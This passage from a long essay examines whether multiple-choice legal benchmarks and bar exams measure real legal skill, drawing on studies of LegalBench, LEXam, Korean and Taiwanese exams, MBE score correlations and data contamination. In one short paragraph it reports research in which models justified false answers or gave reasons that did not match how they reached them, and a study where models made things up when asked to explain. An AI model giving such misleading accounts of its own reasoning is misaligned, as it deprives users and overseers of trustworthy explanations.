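Only the older ruling bears on what the statute means, so lawyers on both sides should agree on the correct answer. A test taker who chooses it shows some understanding of how lawyers argue about meaning, but has not had to construct an argument.

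Test makers can also include "unclear" as a label. Kelsall and colleagues found that a minority of studies did this, so most models had to give a definite verdict even where the law was ambiguous. For subjective labels, Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that reflect how much opinions vary rather than metrics that check for a match with a single answer.

### How contested questions drop out

Leaving disputed questions out is simpler, and in Taiwan this seems to happen twice. Chen and colleagues discarded questions for which the examiners had officially accepted more than one answer, which made accuracy easy to calculate.

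Chen and colleagues then noticed that models did about as well on questions from 2024 as on those from 2020, even when a model's training had ended before the exam took place. They suggest that examiners generally avoid controversial points and recent changes in the law, or accept several answers when they do ask about them. If so, examiners keep much of the contested law out of the exam, and Chen and colleagues then removed much of what was left. The examiners' role is less certain, because Chen and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of scores. LegalBench does something similar in one step by including only tasks whose questions have objectively correct answers.

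Suppose 70 of every 100 questions that reach a law firm are settled and 30 are contested. Two models both handle 95% of the settled questions well. On the contested ones, the first model gives a good analysis 80% of the time and the second 30%. The first model therefore does well on 90.5% of all the firm's questions and the second on 75.5%, but both score 95% on a test of settled questions.

Examiners have good reasons for leaving out questions whose answers are in dispute. Marking a candidate wrong for taking one side would be unfair, and a benchmark with arbitrary answer keys would be less reliable. But leaving these questions out also narrows what the test measures.

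### Nobody marks the reasons

A legal decision can be faulty because of its reasoning, even when its outcome is defensible. Kapoor and colleagues describe a program that the US Social Security Administration uses to check its judgments for mistakes that could lead to a successful appeal. One such mistake is denying someone benefits without addressing one of the medical claims in the application. On appeal, the case would almost certainly go back for a new decision, even if a denial could have been justified. A test that recorded only "grant" or "deny" would miss this mistake.

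Kelsall and colleagues add that judges and the people whom a judgment affects both need an explanation of it. One study in their review, by Luo and colleagues, suggests that labels can hide weaknesses in explanation. The researchers asked models whether online posts violated any of 11 definitions of hate speech from Canadian law and the rules of social media platforms. The models, especially GPT-4, did well on the labels, but when the researchers added "If Yes, explain why" to the prompt, performance fell and the models made more things up. Luo and colleagues thought that their simple prompts might be partly responsible, and the models date from 2023.

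A program can also get the right label by using information that a lawyer predicting the decision would not have. Kapoor and colleagues cite a review which found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so. In many of the others, the researchers had given the program the text of the judgment, including the verdict.

Defenders of set answers can reply that a high score leaves limited room for luck. If a taker who doesn't know an answer still gets it right with probability *g*, a score of *s* implies that she knew the answer to a share (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*) of the questions. For a score of 90% on four-option questions, that share is 87% if she guesses blindly and 80% if she can always rule out two wrong options. However, the formula counts answers reached by a shortcut as knowledge if the shortcut always works.

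They can also point out that a written explanation is a poor record of how a model reached its answer. Kelsall and colleagues cite research in which models justified false answers, or gave reasons that did not match how they had reached the answer. The reasons are still worth marking, because lawyers, clients and courts rely on them and need the argument to be sound, however the model arrived at it.

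Some test makers already mark reasons. According to *JudgmentBench*, Harvey, Thomson Reuters and Vals AI use rubrics in some of their tests.

### Clients, opponents and procedure

The writer of an exam question has already decided which facts matter, which clients rarely do for their lawyers. In a 2024 study by Hagan, which Kelsall and colleagues describe, members of the public tried Google's chatbot Bard on legal problems. Those new to such systems treated it as a search engine, typing phrases like "Tenant rights" or "Evicted by landlord", and got poor answers. A lawyer would have asked when the eviction notice came and what the lease said.

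Legal practitioners told Kelsall and colleagues that clients also often ask about things that are not in any statute, such as how severe a judge is or which strategies the other side's lawyer tends to use. Much of this knowledge exists only in lawyers' heads. A multiple-choice test also can't check whether someone follows the rules of professional conduct, only whether they know them.

Even a task that looks like simple labelling, such as blacking out sensitive passages in documents, can become a dispute when an opponent objects. In *Kaiser Aluminum Warrick, LLC v. US Magnesium LLC* (2023), a case that Kapoor and colleagues cite, the parties disagreed about how much one of them could black out in the documents it had to hand over. The court ordered that party to restore the information relevant to the case. No answer key could have settled this in advance, because the right amount of redaction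 depended on what the parties were arguing about.

These are real gaps, but essay exams have most of them too. The candidate still receives a finished set of facts, can't question the client, faces no opposing lawyer, and has no deadline except the end of the exam. Letting test takers write their own answers does not by itself make a test realistic. Bean and colleagues found that free response was the most common answer format in the benchmarks they reviewed, with 46.4% using it at least in part, yet fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

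A test maker could give a model the whole file of a closed case, including irrelevant emails and contradictory statements, and ask a yes-or-no question about it. This would test whether the model can find what matters in the file, and a program could still score the answer.

The main obstacle is getting such files. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Neel Guha, who led the work on LegalBench, points out that legal benchmarks are expensive to make and that the data is confidential. Exam questions, by contrast, are often public and come with answers.

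Lawyers who want to know how a model will do on their own work may therefore have to test it themselves. According to *From Process to Evidence*, they can rely on a benchmark only when the task, its scale and the documents all resemble those in the benchmark. In most cases, no public benchmark will match. Kelsall and colleagues still see benchmarks as a useful first filter to remove models that lack basic competence before anyone spends time on more realistic tests.

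## What can multiple-choice questions measure well?

Besides screening out weak models, a multiple-choice test can help identify why a model fails. When a memo earns five marks out of ten, the cause may be a forgotten rule, a misread fact, poor organisation or a marker who disliked the style. A multiple-choice question can test a single step while holding most other factors fixed, so a wrong answer has fewer possible explanations.

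### One step at a time

LegalBench's hearsay task shows how this works. US courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside court and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The task describes a piece of evidence and asks whether it is hearsay. The prompt includes the rule, so a model that gets the answer wrong has probably misapplied the rule, not forgotten it. Guha and colleagues sorted the examples into five kinds and compared two early models:

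| Evidence | Examples | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hearsay | 29 | 97% | 97% |
| Conduct that communicates nothing | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Statement made in court | 14 | 57% | 93% |
| Gesture that communicates something, such as pointing | 12 | 33% | 75% |
| Statement offered for some purpose other than its truth | 20 | 25% | 45% |

The last kind is the hardest. Suppose a shopper slips on a wet floor, and a witness testifies that another customer had told the manager about the water an hour earlier. The remark is hearsay if the shopper's lawyer uses it to prove that the floor was wet, but not if she uses it to prove that the manager had been warned. GPT-4 got most of these examples wrong, which its balanced accuracy of 83.8% on the whole task doesn't reveal. The groups are too small for firm statistics, as Guha and colleagues point out, and today's models would probably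 do better, but a developer could still see from this table what to work on.

A tester can also change one part of the prompt and measure the effect on the score. Guha and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 some tasks in two versions, one that only named the legal rule and one that spelled it out. Spelling it out clearly helped on four tasks, including the one about which law governs a sale, and made little difference or did harm on the others. They suggest that the model may already have learned some rules well in training, and that some of the facts were too hard for it even when the prompt spelled out the rule.

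The same technique works on a real exam. *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark* (Oh, Hwang and On, 2025) tested more than 30 models on 283 five-option questions from the 2024 and 2025 Korean bar exams, once unaided and once with the precedents that experts had cited in their solutions. With the precedents, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 66.1% to 89.3%, and GPT-5 from 53.9% to 84.2%. Most of their unaided errors therefore came from not knowing Korean case law. Small models trained to reason knew less law than large models without that training, but used it better. The small models averaged 37.5% unaided, compared with 43.3% for the large ones, but both groups averaged about 71% with the precedents.

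In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) kept the required knowledge the same and made it harder to apply. They took Korean exam questions from many fields, including law, and listed the rules and facts behind each one. A model then wrote new multiple-choice questions that could be answered using only that list. In the easier questions, one rule is relevant and the test-taker must judge whether the facts meet its condition. In the harder ones, two or more rules compete and the test-taker must decide which one governs.

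In 30 matched sets of questions, misapplied knowledge caused 37.3% of three Korean models' errors on the original questions, 60.0% on the easier new ones and 76.9% on the harder new ones. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that a small model had answered wrongly, so these are not a fair sample of exam questions. But they show that a multiple-choice question can require a test-taker to choose between competing rules, which is a large part of legal analysis.

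A good rubric can also break an essay into separate points, but a test taker who doesn't notice that a time limit applies to the builder's unpaid bill loses the marks for the rule and its application too, even if she knew both. A multiple-choice question can state the issue and test whether she knows the rule and can apply it.

### The arithmetic of many short questions

Short questions also cover more law than essays do. The bar exam's multiple-choice part tests all seven of its subjects, while six essays may not cover mortgages, so a candidate who knows nothing about them may lose no marks.

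The Spearman-Brown formula, named after two psychologists who each published it in 1910, shows how reliability grows with the number of questions. It starts from the reliability of a single question, *r*, which is the correlation between takers' results on that question and their results on another of the same kind. A test of *k* such questions has the reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As an illustration, a single multiple-choice question might have a reliability of only 0.05, because one right answer could easily be a guess. A test of 200 such questions would have a reliability of 10 / 10.95, or about 0.91. An essay contains much more information, so its reliability might be 0.35. Six essays would then have a combined reliability of 2.1 / 2.75, or about 0.76, and it would take 20 to match the multiple-choice test.

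The comparison is a little unfair to essays, since 200 questions take a bar candidate six hours. At half an hour per essay, a candidate could write 12 in that time, with a combined reliability of 0.87. The argument from time is even weaker for language models, which can write 200 essays without getting tired. For a model, the cost of marking limits the number of essays.

A long test also lets testers estimate how precise a score is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions the tester could have asked. If a model gets 87% of 200 questions right, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 82% to 92%.

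A tester can compare two models more precisely than these intervals suggest if both answer the same questions. If a rival scores 83% and the scores are treated as separate samples, the 4-point difference has a margin of about 7 points either way and could easily be chance. But the models may get mostly the same questions right. If exactly one model is right on only 14 questions, the first on 11 and the rival on 3, the margin shrinks to about 3.6 points, and the first model is probably better. Miller recommends this paired comparison wherever it is practical.

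Miller's method also shows when a test is less precise than it looks. Questions about the same document are not independent, because a taker who misunderstands the document may get them all wrong. On one general reading test, allowing for this tripled the standard error. The same problem arises in law, where CUAD, the collection of marked-up contracts, has 13,000 expert labels from only 500 contracts.

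### Marking without a lawyer

Benchmark builders defend set answers mainly because of cost. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2024) note in *Building GenAI Benchmarks* that an ordinary online worker who checks a model's answers costs $15 to $30 an hour, while a lawyer can charge $1,000 or more. Testers who rely on lawyers therefore use fewer questions, may get only one opinion on each answer, and can't afford to repeat the work for each new model.

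If a lawyer charges 300 dollars an hour and spends ten minutes on each essay, marking 200 essays would cost 10,000 dollars per model, or about 1.5 million dollars for the 149 models on Vals AI's LegalBench leaderboard. A program can mark 200 multiple-choice answers for almost nothing, and it gives the same marks each time. Language models can also mark essays cheaply, but they have biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

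Fixed answers still depend on a lawyer's judgment, but the lawyer makes each judgment only once, when writing the key. Writing the key can be expensive. The law students who labelled CUAD's contracts each had 70 to 100 hours of training, and supervising attorneys helped review their work. By the project's estimate, the dataset would have cost more than $2 million without volunteers. Guha and colleagues add that, because of such costs, legal benchmarks tend to reflect the interests of institutions that can pay for them.

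Some builders save money by using existing judgments. In a Thomson Reuters test, for instance, a model decides whether a cited passage directly supports, indirectly supports or contradicts a passage from a court's opinion. Chen and colleagues explain that the answer key comes from the judge's own signal word, such as "see" for support or "contra" for contradiction. But according to Guha and colleagues' chapter, courts are less likely to publish an opinion when the outcome is obvious, so a test built from opinions may contain too many close cases.

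### A precise answer to the wrong question

None of this shows that the test measures the right thing. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ability behind the 200 multiple-choice questions correlates at 0.7 with skill at advising clients, and the ability behind the six essays correlates at 0.9. Random error lowers the correlation for the actual scores, multiplying each figure by the square root of that part's reliability. The multiple-choice score would then correlate at about 0.67 with advising skill and the essay score at just under 0.8, so the essays would be the better guide despite being much less reliable.

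Guha and colleagues describe multiple-choice and classification formats as cheaper and simpler, but argue in their chapter that these formats miss how a lawyer identifies the relevant principle and applies it to the facts. In their view, a correct letter alone gives little insight into whether a model can do either. This is too pessimistic about application, since the hearsay results gave quite detailed insight into it. Their criticism is stronger for questions that require no application. Kim and colleagues used a model to classify 7,340 questions from three Korean multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 61.1% needed only recall, such as one asking how many justices sit on the Constitutional Court. Even in the benchmark made from professional licensing exams, about half the questions needed only recall.

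### Remembering the rule or remembering the question

Recall is worth testing because lawyers have to know a lot of law. But a model that has read an exam question and its answer may pick the right option without knowing the rule. In their chapter, Guha and colleagues consider it highly likely that commercial models have trained on many publicly available benchmarks. Benchmark builders therefore have to choose between publishing their questions, so that others can check them, and keeping the scores meaningful.

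*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that audits found signs that more than 16% of MMLU had leaked into the training data of Llama 2, a 2023 model. Leakage on that scale would not raise a high score much. If a model gets every leaked question right and scores 87% overall, it must have got about 84.5% of the others right. If half the questions had leaked, the figure would be 74%.

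Researchers test for memorisation by changing the questions. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct option so that a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on a private set of exam questions. The models were unlikely to have seen the private questions, so most of the fall probably has another cause, such as the difficulty of rejecting every option. The extra fall on MMLU is a better sign of memorisation.

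There is little direct evidence on law. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had a model rewrite MMLU questions so that they described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Six models' average accuracy on law fell from 63.5% to 43.7%. But there were only about 17 law questions, and the new wording may have made them harder to understand. One model, DeepSeek-R1, scored only 29% on the original questions across all subjects, which suggests that something went wrong in the test. In the Taiwanese exams, by contrast, models did about as well on questions from after their training as on older ones.

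Tax law allows a cleaner check, because a program can calculate the answers to altered questions. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, used SARA, a set of tax cases that LegalBench also uses. They first tested memory by asking models to pick out a case's original wording from a list of paraphrases. Then they changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30%, changed the numbers in the tax rules, and calculated the correct results with a program that encodes the statute. They concluded that leakage had partly inflated the models' scores, and that the scores were unstable when the cases and rules changed. When questions leak, testers can use the same method to produce new ones with reliable answer keys, at least for rules that a program can calculate.

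### Applying a rule and finding it

A question that supplies the rule doesn't test whether the model would have found it. In the Korean bar exam test, the precedents came from expert solutions, so experts had already done the legal research. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes perfect retrieval. A lawyer would have to search for those precedents and might find the wrong ones.

*CLaw* (2025) tested ten models on reciting Chinese statutes and on analysing cases, where they had to work out from the facts which articles applied. Models that recited statutes more accurately generally also got better ratings for their case analysis. Doubao-1.5-Pro was an exception. It was among the strongest at reciting but did worse on the cases than models that remembered less, so knowing a law by heart doesn't guarantee that a model will recognise when it applies.

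Multiple-choice questions can test, to a limited extent, whether someone can find the relevant statute. In *CALRK-Bench* (2026), which uses Korean law, some wrong options are statutes that courts often cite alongside the correct one, so recognising the area of law isn't enough to answer correctly. But test-takers still choose from a list that includes the right statute, and the benchmark excludes cases whose interpretation is controversial.

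LegalBench has similar limits. Guha and colleagues write that its tasks test each step of an analysis separately, while an exam or a client's problem requires a lawyer to carry one set of facts through all of them. A model that gets each of four steps right 90% of the time would get all four right about 66% of the time, if its errors were independent. The original benchmark also left out long documents and reasoning by analogy from earlier cases. Guha and colleagues worried that people might use its scores as the sole justification for deploying a model.

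### What a high score supports

A model that gets 87% on 200 newly written questions in the style of the bar exam would probably get between 82% and 92% on other questions of the same kind. It knows most of the settled rules in those subjects and can usually apply them to a short, complete set of facts when the answer is one of four options. If the questions had supplied the rules, the score would be evidence only that the model can apply them. A model that scored 60% on the same questions is almost certainly worse at this, and a lawyer would have good reason not to rely on its memory of the law.

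A score supports a much stronger claim when the job itself is to choose a label. Many of LegalBench's interpretation tasks come from real uses, such as finding the clauses in a contract that give a right to audit. GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 97.9% on that task in 2023. Suppose a company has 10,000 clauses to check, 100 of which contain an audit right, and the model is equally accurate on clauses with and without one. It would find about 98 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 208 others. A lawyer would read about 300 clauses instead of 10,000 and miss about two audit rights.

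## Among human lawyers, do multiple-choice scores go with other legal skills?

Most US states license lawyers partly by multiple choice, so bar examiners can compare how the same people do in different formats. In the Uniform Bar Examination, the version that most states have used, the 200 multiple-choice questions of the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE) count for half of the score. Six half-hour essays, the Multistate Essay Examination (MEE), count for 30%. Two 90-minute tasks, the Multistate Performance Test (MPT), make up the other 20%. For each performance task, the candidate receives a file of documents and the relevant law and writes something a new lawyer might have to write, such as a memo or a client letter.

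Unlike the MBE and the essays, the performance test does not require candidates to remember the law, which makes it the part most like the memo about Lena's scooter.

### The bar exam in two formats

In *Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores* (2008), Case, then NCBE's director of testing, compared these parts in nine states and territories that had used two performance tests in February 2008. Five of the nine wrote their own essay questions and four used the MEE. MBE scores correlated at 0.55 with the local essays, 0.58 with the MEE and 0.38 with the performance test. These are ordinary correlations, based on scores rather than ranks.

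Later figures are a little higher. Albanese (2016), also writing for NCBE, combined the essays and performance tests into one written score. Its correlation with the MBE averaged 0.66 across 14 jurisdictions in July 2015 and 0.60 across 17 in February 2016. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.66 means that, of two randomly chosen candidates, the one with the higher MBE score also has the higher written score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

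The correlations behind these averages ranged from 0.44 in one jurisdiction to 0.81 in another in July 2015. Albanese treats a low correlation as a possible sign of inconsistent marking, because he thinks the two parts measure fundamentally similar abilities. He may be right, but he is assuming part of what a critic of multiple choice would dispute. Markers who consistently rewarded some skill that the MBE misses would also produce a low correlation.

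### Correcting for unreliable marking

Some of the disagreement between the two parts is noise. One candidate gets an essay topic she revised the night before, and another gets a strict marker. Statisticians estimate what the correlation would be without this noise by dividing the observed figure by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

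Case puts the reliability of the MBE at 0.90 and that of the six MEE essays at 0.67. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.58 by the square root of the product of these reliabilities (about 0.78) gives a corrected correlation of roughly 0.75. Case published a corrected figure of 0.78, probably because of how the calculation combined the four jurisdictions. The table gives Case's published figures for 2008. The corrected figures for 2015 and 2016 come from applying the same formula to Albanese's averages, with his MBE reliability of 0.92.

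| Sitting | Written part | Reliability of written part | Correlation with MBE | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 | Local essays | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| February 2008 | MEE | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| February 2008 | Performance test | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| July 2015 | Essays and performance test | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| February 2016 | Essays and performance test | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

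An employer looking at a candidate's actual scores should use the uncorrected correlation, because those scores contain noise. The corrected correlation is better evidence about construct validity. If it were 1, the two parts would rank candidates in the same order once the noise was removed, but none of the corrected correlations here is close to 1. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 61% for the MBE and the MEE but only 34% for the MBE and the performance test.

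Performance test scores probably track MBE scores less closely than essay scores do because the performance test supplies the law. A good memory for rules helps much less on it than on the MBE or the essays. If so, part of the strong link between multiple-choice and essay scores comes from recall, and the link is weaker for the task that most resembles legal work.

The correction depends on good estimates of reliability, and those for the performance test come from only two tasks per candidate. If the performance test's true reliability were 0.60 instead of 0.46, the corrected correlation with the MBE would be 0.52, not 0.58. Better estimates would take a lot of exam time. Case calculates that a performance test would need 22 tasks, or 33 hours, to reach a reliability of 0.90.

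These figures are also for the MBE, whose examiners test new questions before counting them toward scores. In February 2025 California replaced the MBE with its own multiple-choice exam, which the ABA Journal (2026) calls "ill-fated". Candidates complained of software crashes and questions with typos and missing facts. The State Bar of California later disclosed that a contractor had used AI to help write 23 of the 171 scored multiple-choice questions. California has since gone back to the MBE.

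Bad questions that only add noise lower a correlation slightly. If they had cut the MBE's reliability from 0.92 to 0.80, Albanese's correlation of 0.66 would have fallen only to about 0.62. Bad questions do more harm to individual candidates near the pass mark, and to the test's validity if they reward something other than legal skill.

### From the exam to the office

Scores on two exams can correlate even if neither predicts how well someone practises law, so researchers who want to test that prediction need a measure of good lawyering that is not another exam. Marjorie Shultz and Sheldon Zedeck of the University of California, Berkeley, built one from interviews and focus groups with the law school's teachers, students and alumni. They identified 26 skills, including writing, negotiation and practical judgment, and collected hundreds of examples of lawyers showing each skill well or badly.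 They then asked 9,555 alumni what level of performance each example showed. To rate a lawyer on a skill, a colleague chooses the level whose examples fit that lawyer best.

Researchers in Nevada used the scales to compare bar scores with performance at work. They contacted 1,414 lawyers who had sat the Nevada exam from 2014 to early 2020 and later joined the state's bar, and 524 of them took part. Each participant named supervisors, peers and a judge, who rated the participant from 1 to 5 on the 26 skills. The researchers then examined how the ratings varied with participants' scores on their first attempt at the exam.

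MBE scores explained at most 10% of the variation in any group's ratings, a correlation of no more than about 0.32. After controlling for age, sex, ethnicity and time since the exam, a lawyer whose MBE score was one standard deviation higher got ratings about 0.1 points higher from supervisors, 0.15 higher from judges and no higher from peers. *Nevada Lawyer* (2023), the State Bar's magazine, described the link as "negligible, although positive".

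The written parts did no better. Nevada's own essays explained at most 2% of the variation, and the performance test at most 3%. By this measure, if the MBE fails to capture what makes a good lawyer, so do essays and simulated tasks, and replacing multiple choice with writing would not have helped.

The study may understate all of these links. The researchers expressed each effect as a percentage of five points, but nearly all of the ratings fell between three and five. Participants' ratings of themselves had a standard deviation of 0.44, so a rise of 0.1 would be almost a quarter of the usual spread. The ratings were also noisy, as supervisors, peers and judges agreed only modestly about the same lawyer, and participants had chosen their own raters. If the reliability of the ratings were 0.4, a figure assumed for illustration, correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation of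 0.32 to about 0.53. That would be a useful link, but still much weaker than the one between the MBE and the essays.

Other evidence on practising lawyers is thinner. In 2021 Foster gave a simulated MBE to 16 lawyers with the "super lawyer" distinction. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest got the fewest answers right. The sample was small and the lawyers had no reason to try hard, but the result fits the common experience that lawyers forget law they don't use. Kinsler (2017) studied 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee and found that those who passed the bar exam on their second attempt were twice as likely to face professional discipline as those who passed on their first. But authorities disciplined only about 0.25% of US lawyers in 2019, often for misconduct that has little to do with legal reasoning.

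According to Weatherford (2025), in *Nevada's New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, the state's supreme court approved a three-part replacement for its bar exam in May 2025 that includes supervised work with clients. The commission that designed it wanted to keep multiple choice, and proposed a multiple-choice test of basic legal knowledge that students would take after their first-year courses, followed later by practical written tasks.

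### When only those who pass go on

Everyone in the Nevada sample had eventually passed the bar exam. Nobody knows how the people who never passed would have done as lawyers, and leaving them out can hide a real link between scores and skill.

The same problem is easier to see in England and Wales, which have a two-stage exam. Since 2021, people who want to become solicitors, the lawyers who advise most clients there, have taken the Solicitors Qualifying Examination (SQE). The first stage, SQE1, consists of two papers of 180 multiple-choice questions each, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Solicitors Qualifying Examination Annual Report 2024/25*. The second stage, SQE2, tests practical skills such as interviewing a client, arguing in court and drafting documents. Candidates normally have to pass SQE1 before taking SQE2.

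In 2024/25, the pass rate for SQE2, the practical skills stage of the solicitors' exam, rose from 76% to 81% (Solicitors Journal's *SQE assessment deemed robust and reliable*). This doesn't show that people who do well on SQE1, the multiple-choice stage, also have practical skills, because we don't know how many of the people who failed SQE1 would have passed SQE2. If 80% of them would have passed, SQE1 results would have been almost no help to the regulator in predicting practical skill.

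Comparing the two scores of each SQE2 candidate would not solve the problem, because all of these candidates did fairly well on SQE1. Their scores are closer together than those of everyone who sat it, so other differences between them, and plain luck, account for more of their results in the second stage. If the relation between the scores is a straight line with even scatter, the correlation among those who passed is

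r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

where ρ is the correlation that would appear if everyone took both stages. The other quantity, u, is the standard deviation of the first-stage scores among those who passed, divided by the standard deviation among all takers. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and half the candidates pass, which makes u about 0.60. A true correlation of 0.6 would then shrink to 0.41 among the candidates who went on, and one of 0.8 would shrink to 0.63. A researcher who knows u can run the formula backwards and recover the original figure.

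Bar candidates sit the MBE and the written parts together, so this kind of selection doesn't affect the correlations between them. A milder kind does, because nearly all candidates have finished law school. Scores on the two formats would probably correlate more strongly if the takers included people who had never studied law.

### What the NextGen exam changed

NCBE explains in *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) that legal practice had changed while the exam stayed largely the same. It wanted to test what new lawyers can do with their knowledge as well as what they know. The NextGen exam therefore covers client counselling, negotiation and legal research alongside legal writing and issue spotting. Each of its new question sets gives candidates one set of facts or documents and several questions about it, some multiple choice and some requiring a short written answer.

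According to *The NextGen Bar Exam Is Here*, a page from Themis, which sells bar preparation courses, stand-alone multiple-choice questions still count for 49% of the score on the new exam, compared with 50% on the old one. Question sets count for 21% and performance tasks for 30%. The main loss is the traditional essay, in which candidates had to find the issues and write out the rules from memory.

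NCBE tried out a complete version of the new exam in October 2024 on more than 2,000 people who had just taken the old one. It then used factor analysis, which looks for the smallest number of underlying abilities that could explain why people who do well on some questions also do well on others. NCBE concluded that the exam measures a single competence, with related facets for the different kinds of question. The single competence supports adding the marks into one score, but the facets mean that the format made some difference to who did well, as in the older correlations.

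In the trials, candidates did not always score lower on written questions than on multiple-choice ones. In a January 2024 field test with more than 4,000 students and recent graduates, candidates averaged 48% on single-answer multiple-choice questions and between 51% and 63% on written questions, depending on the type. In the October trial, candidates averaged 55% on short written answers and 73% on multiple-choice questions with several correct options. Among people, then, the size and even the direction of the gap between the two formats depend on the questions that examiners set.

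In the field test, graders marked 44% of the written answers twice, and about 30% of these pairs of marks were far enough apart to need a third decision. NCBE reports that most of the variation in marks still came from differences between candidates. Two graders now mark every written answer independently.

The first real sitting, on 28 and 29 July 2026, revealed little about legal skill. In Washington state, a network fault at the convention centre in Yakima left 647 people unable to take the exam, NCBE reported. Hill (2026), in *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund*, writes that 171 candidates sat a replacement exam on 3 September, and that the state offered others admission without one. The offer may produce a group of lawyers whom no bar exam selected. Ratings of their work in a few years would help to show what the exam adds, although these lawyers chose this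 route and may differ in other ways from those who took the exam.

Outsiders can't use the July results to compare formats because each candidate gets one score between 500 and 750, with no separate scores for different kinds of question (NCBE, 2026). Most candidates still took the old exam that month, including 44,472 who sat the MBE.

### Why the link may not hold for models

MBE scores predict fairly well how well candidates write essays about the same law. They predict results on performance tasks less well, and the one large study of lawyers at work found little connection between MBE scores and colleagues' ratings. This evidence partly rebuts Kapoor and colleagues, who doubted that bar questions show other legal skills even in people.

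Even the strong link between multiple-choice and essay scores depends on how people learn law. A student learns the hearsay rule by reading cases in which lawyers argued over it, answering a teacher's questions about it, and writing exam answers that apply it. This work improves both her memory of the rule and her ability to argue about it. It is hard to get much better at one without the other during three years of law school. AccessLex (2024), a non-profit that studies legal education, describes research on ten years of graduates from two US law schools in which final grades were the strongest predictor of bar exam success.

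Shared training can produce such a correlation. If the amount and quality of people's legal training account for 80% of the variation in multiple-choice skill and 80% of the variation in essay skill, and the remaining variation in each is unrelated to the other, the two skills will have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as the corrected figures for the bar exam. In a population where shared training accounted for only 30% of each, the correlation would be 0.3, even with the same tests.

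Foster's lawyers may be a small example of this in people. After decades of specialised practice, their skills no longer depended on the training the MBE covers, and their scores no longer reflected how well they did their jobs.

Language models differ from one another in ways that law graduates do not. One developer may train its model on many exam questions with answer keys, while another pays lawyers to write and correct memos. Either kind of training could raise a model's score on one task and barely change its score on the other. A model can also be trained on thousands of statutes and judgments without ever having to defend a reading of one to a teacher, a client or a judge.

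Differences in general strength could still make the formats agree more closely among models than among people, but that would be little help to a law firm choosing between two of the strongest models. The 0.66 correlation from the bar exam is an average over people who had all been to law school, so it can't be applied to a model with the same MBE score, and the correlation for models has to be measured by testing models.

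## What happens when the same law is asked in both formats?

The cleanest way to compare formats in language models would be to ask them each legal question twice, once with answer options and once without. Researchers have done this in mathematics and science, but their tests contain little law. The closest large comparison in law is LEXam (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), which tested dozens of models on questions from 340 exams at the University of Zurich's law faculty. However, its open-ended and multiple-choice sets contain different questions and cover a different mix of courses.

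### How LEXam builds its options

The exams come from 116 courses taught between 2016 and 2023, in German and English. Each of the 2,841 open-ended questions has a reference answer written by a professor, which averages about 250 words. Three model judges each compare a model's answer with the professor's and mark it from 0 to 1, and the lowest mark counts. A check against three Swiss-trained lawyers supported this method.

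The 4,696 multiple-choice questions never appeared in the exams in that form. Fan and colleagues started with 398 multiple-choice and 363 true-or-false questions. They split these into stems, which give the context, and statements, which are either true or false. They then drew two to five statements at random for each new question and made the options out of combinations of them. An invented question in this style, with three statements, might read:

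> Anna rents a flat in Zurich from Beat. They agreed on the lease orally. Which statements are correct?
>
> i. The lease is void because it is not in writing.
> ii. Beat's claim for unpaid rent expires after five years.
> iii. Beat must give Anna a deadline to pay before he can end the lease over unpaid rent.
>
> A. Only i
> B. i and ii
> C. ii and iii
> D. None of the statements
>
> Key: C

Three statements allow eight combinations, and the answer choices here include four of them. A test taker who knows that an oral lease is valid can rule out A and B. If she also knows the time limit for rent, she can choose C without knowing whether iii is true. If the choices included all eight combinations, she would need to know about iii as well.

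### The same questions with 4 to 32 options

Fan and colleagues tested this effect on 385 Swiss law questions, each with five statements. They kept the stem and the statements the same and changed only the number of options. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of seven models answered correctly. The last column shows their average marks, out of 100, on LEXam's open-ended questions.

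| Model | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options | Open-ended mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 51.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 | 48.6 | 40.4 | 33.0 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 36.1 | 28.9 | 16.0 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.0 | 42.3 | 33.2 | 26.3 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.5 | 44.1 | 36.9 | 24.9 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 36.4 | 22.6 | 21.8 | 56.9 |
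| o3-mini | 50.0 | 33.5 | 24.5 | 17.0 | 48.1 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the differences partly to guessing and to misleading cues in the options, and warn that ordinary multiple-choice tests may overstate models' ability. Guessing can explain some of the fall, since a blind guess is right 25% of the time with 4 options and about 3% with 32. After the earlier correction for lucky guesses, (*s* − *g*) / (1 − *g*), Gemini's 68.6% becomes about 58% and its 35.6% becomes about 34%.

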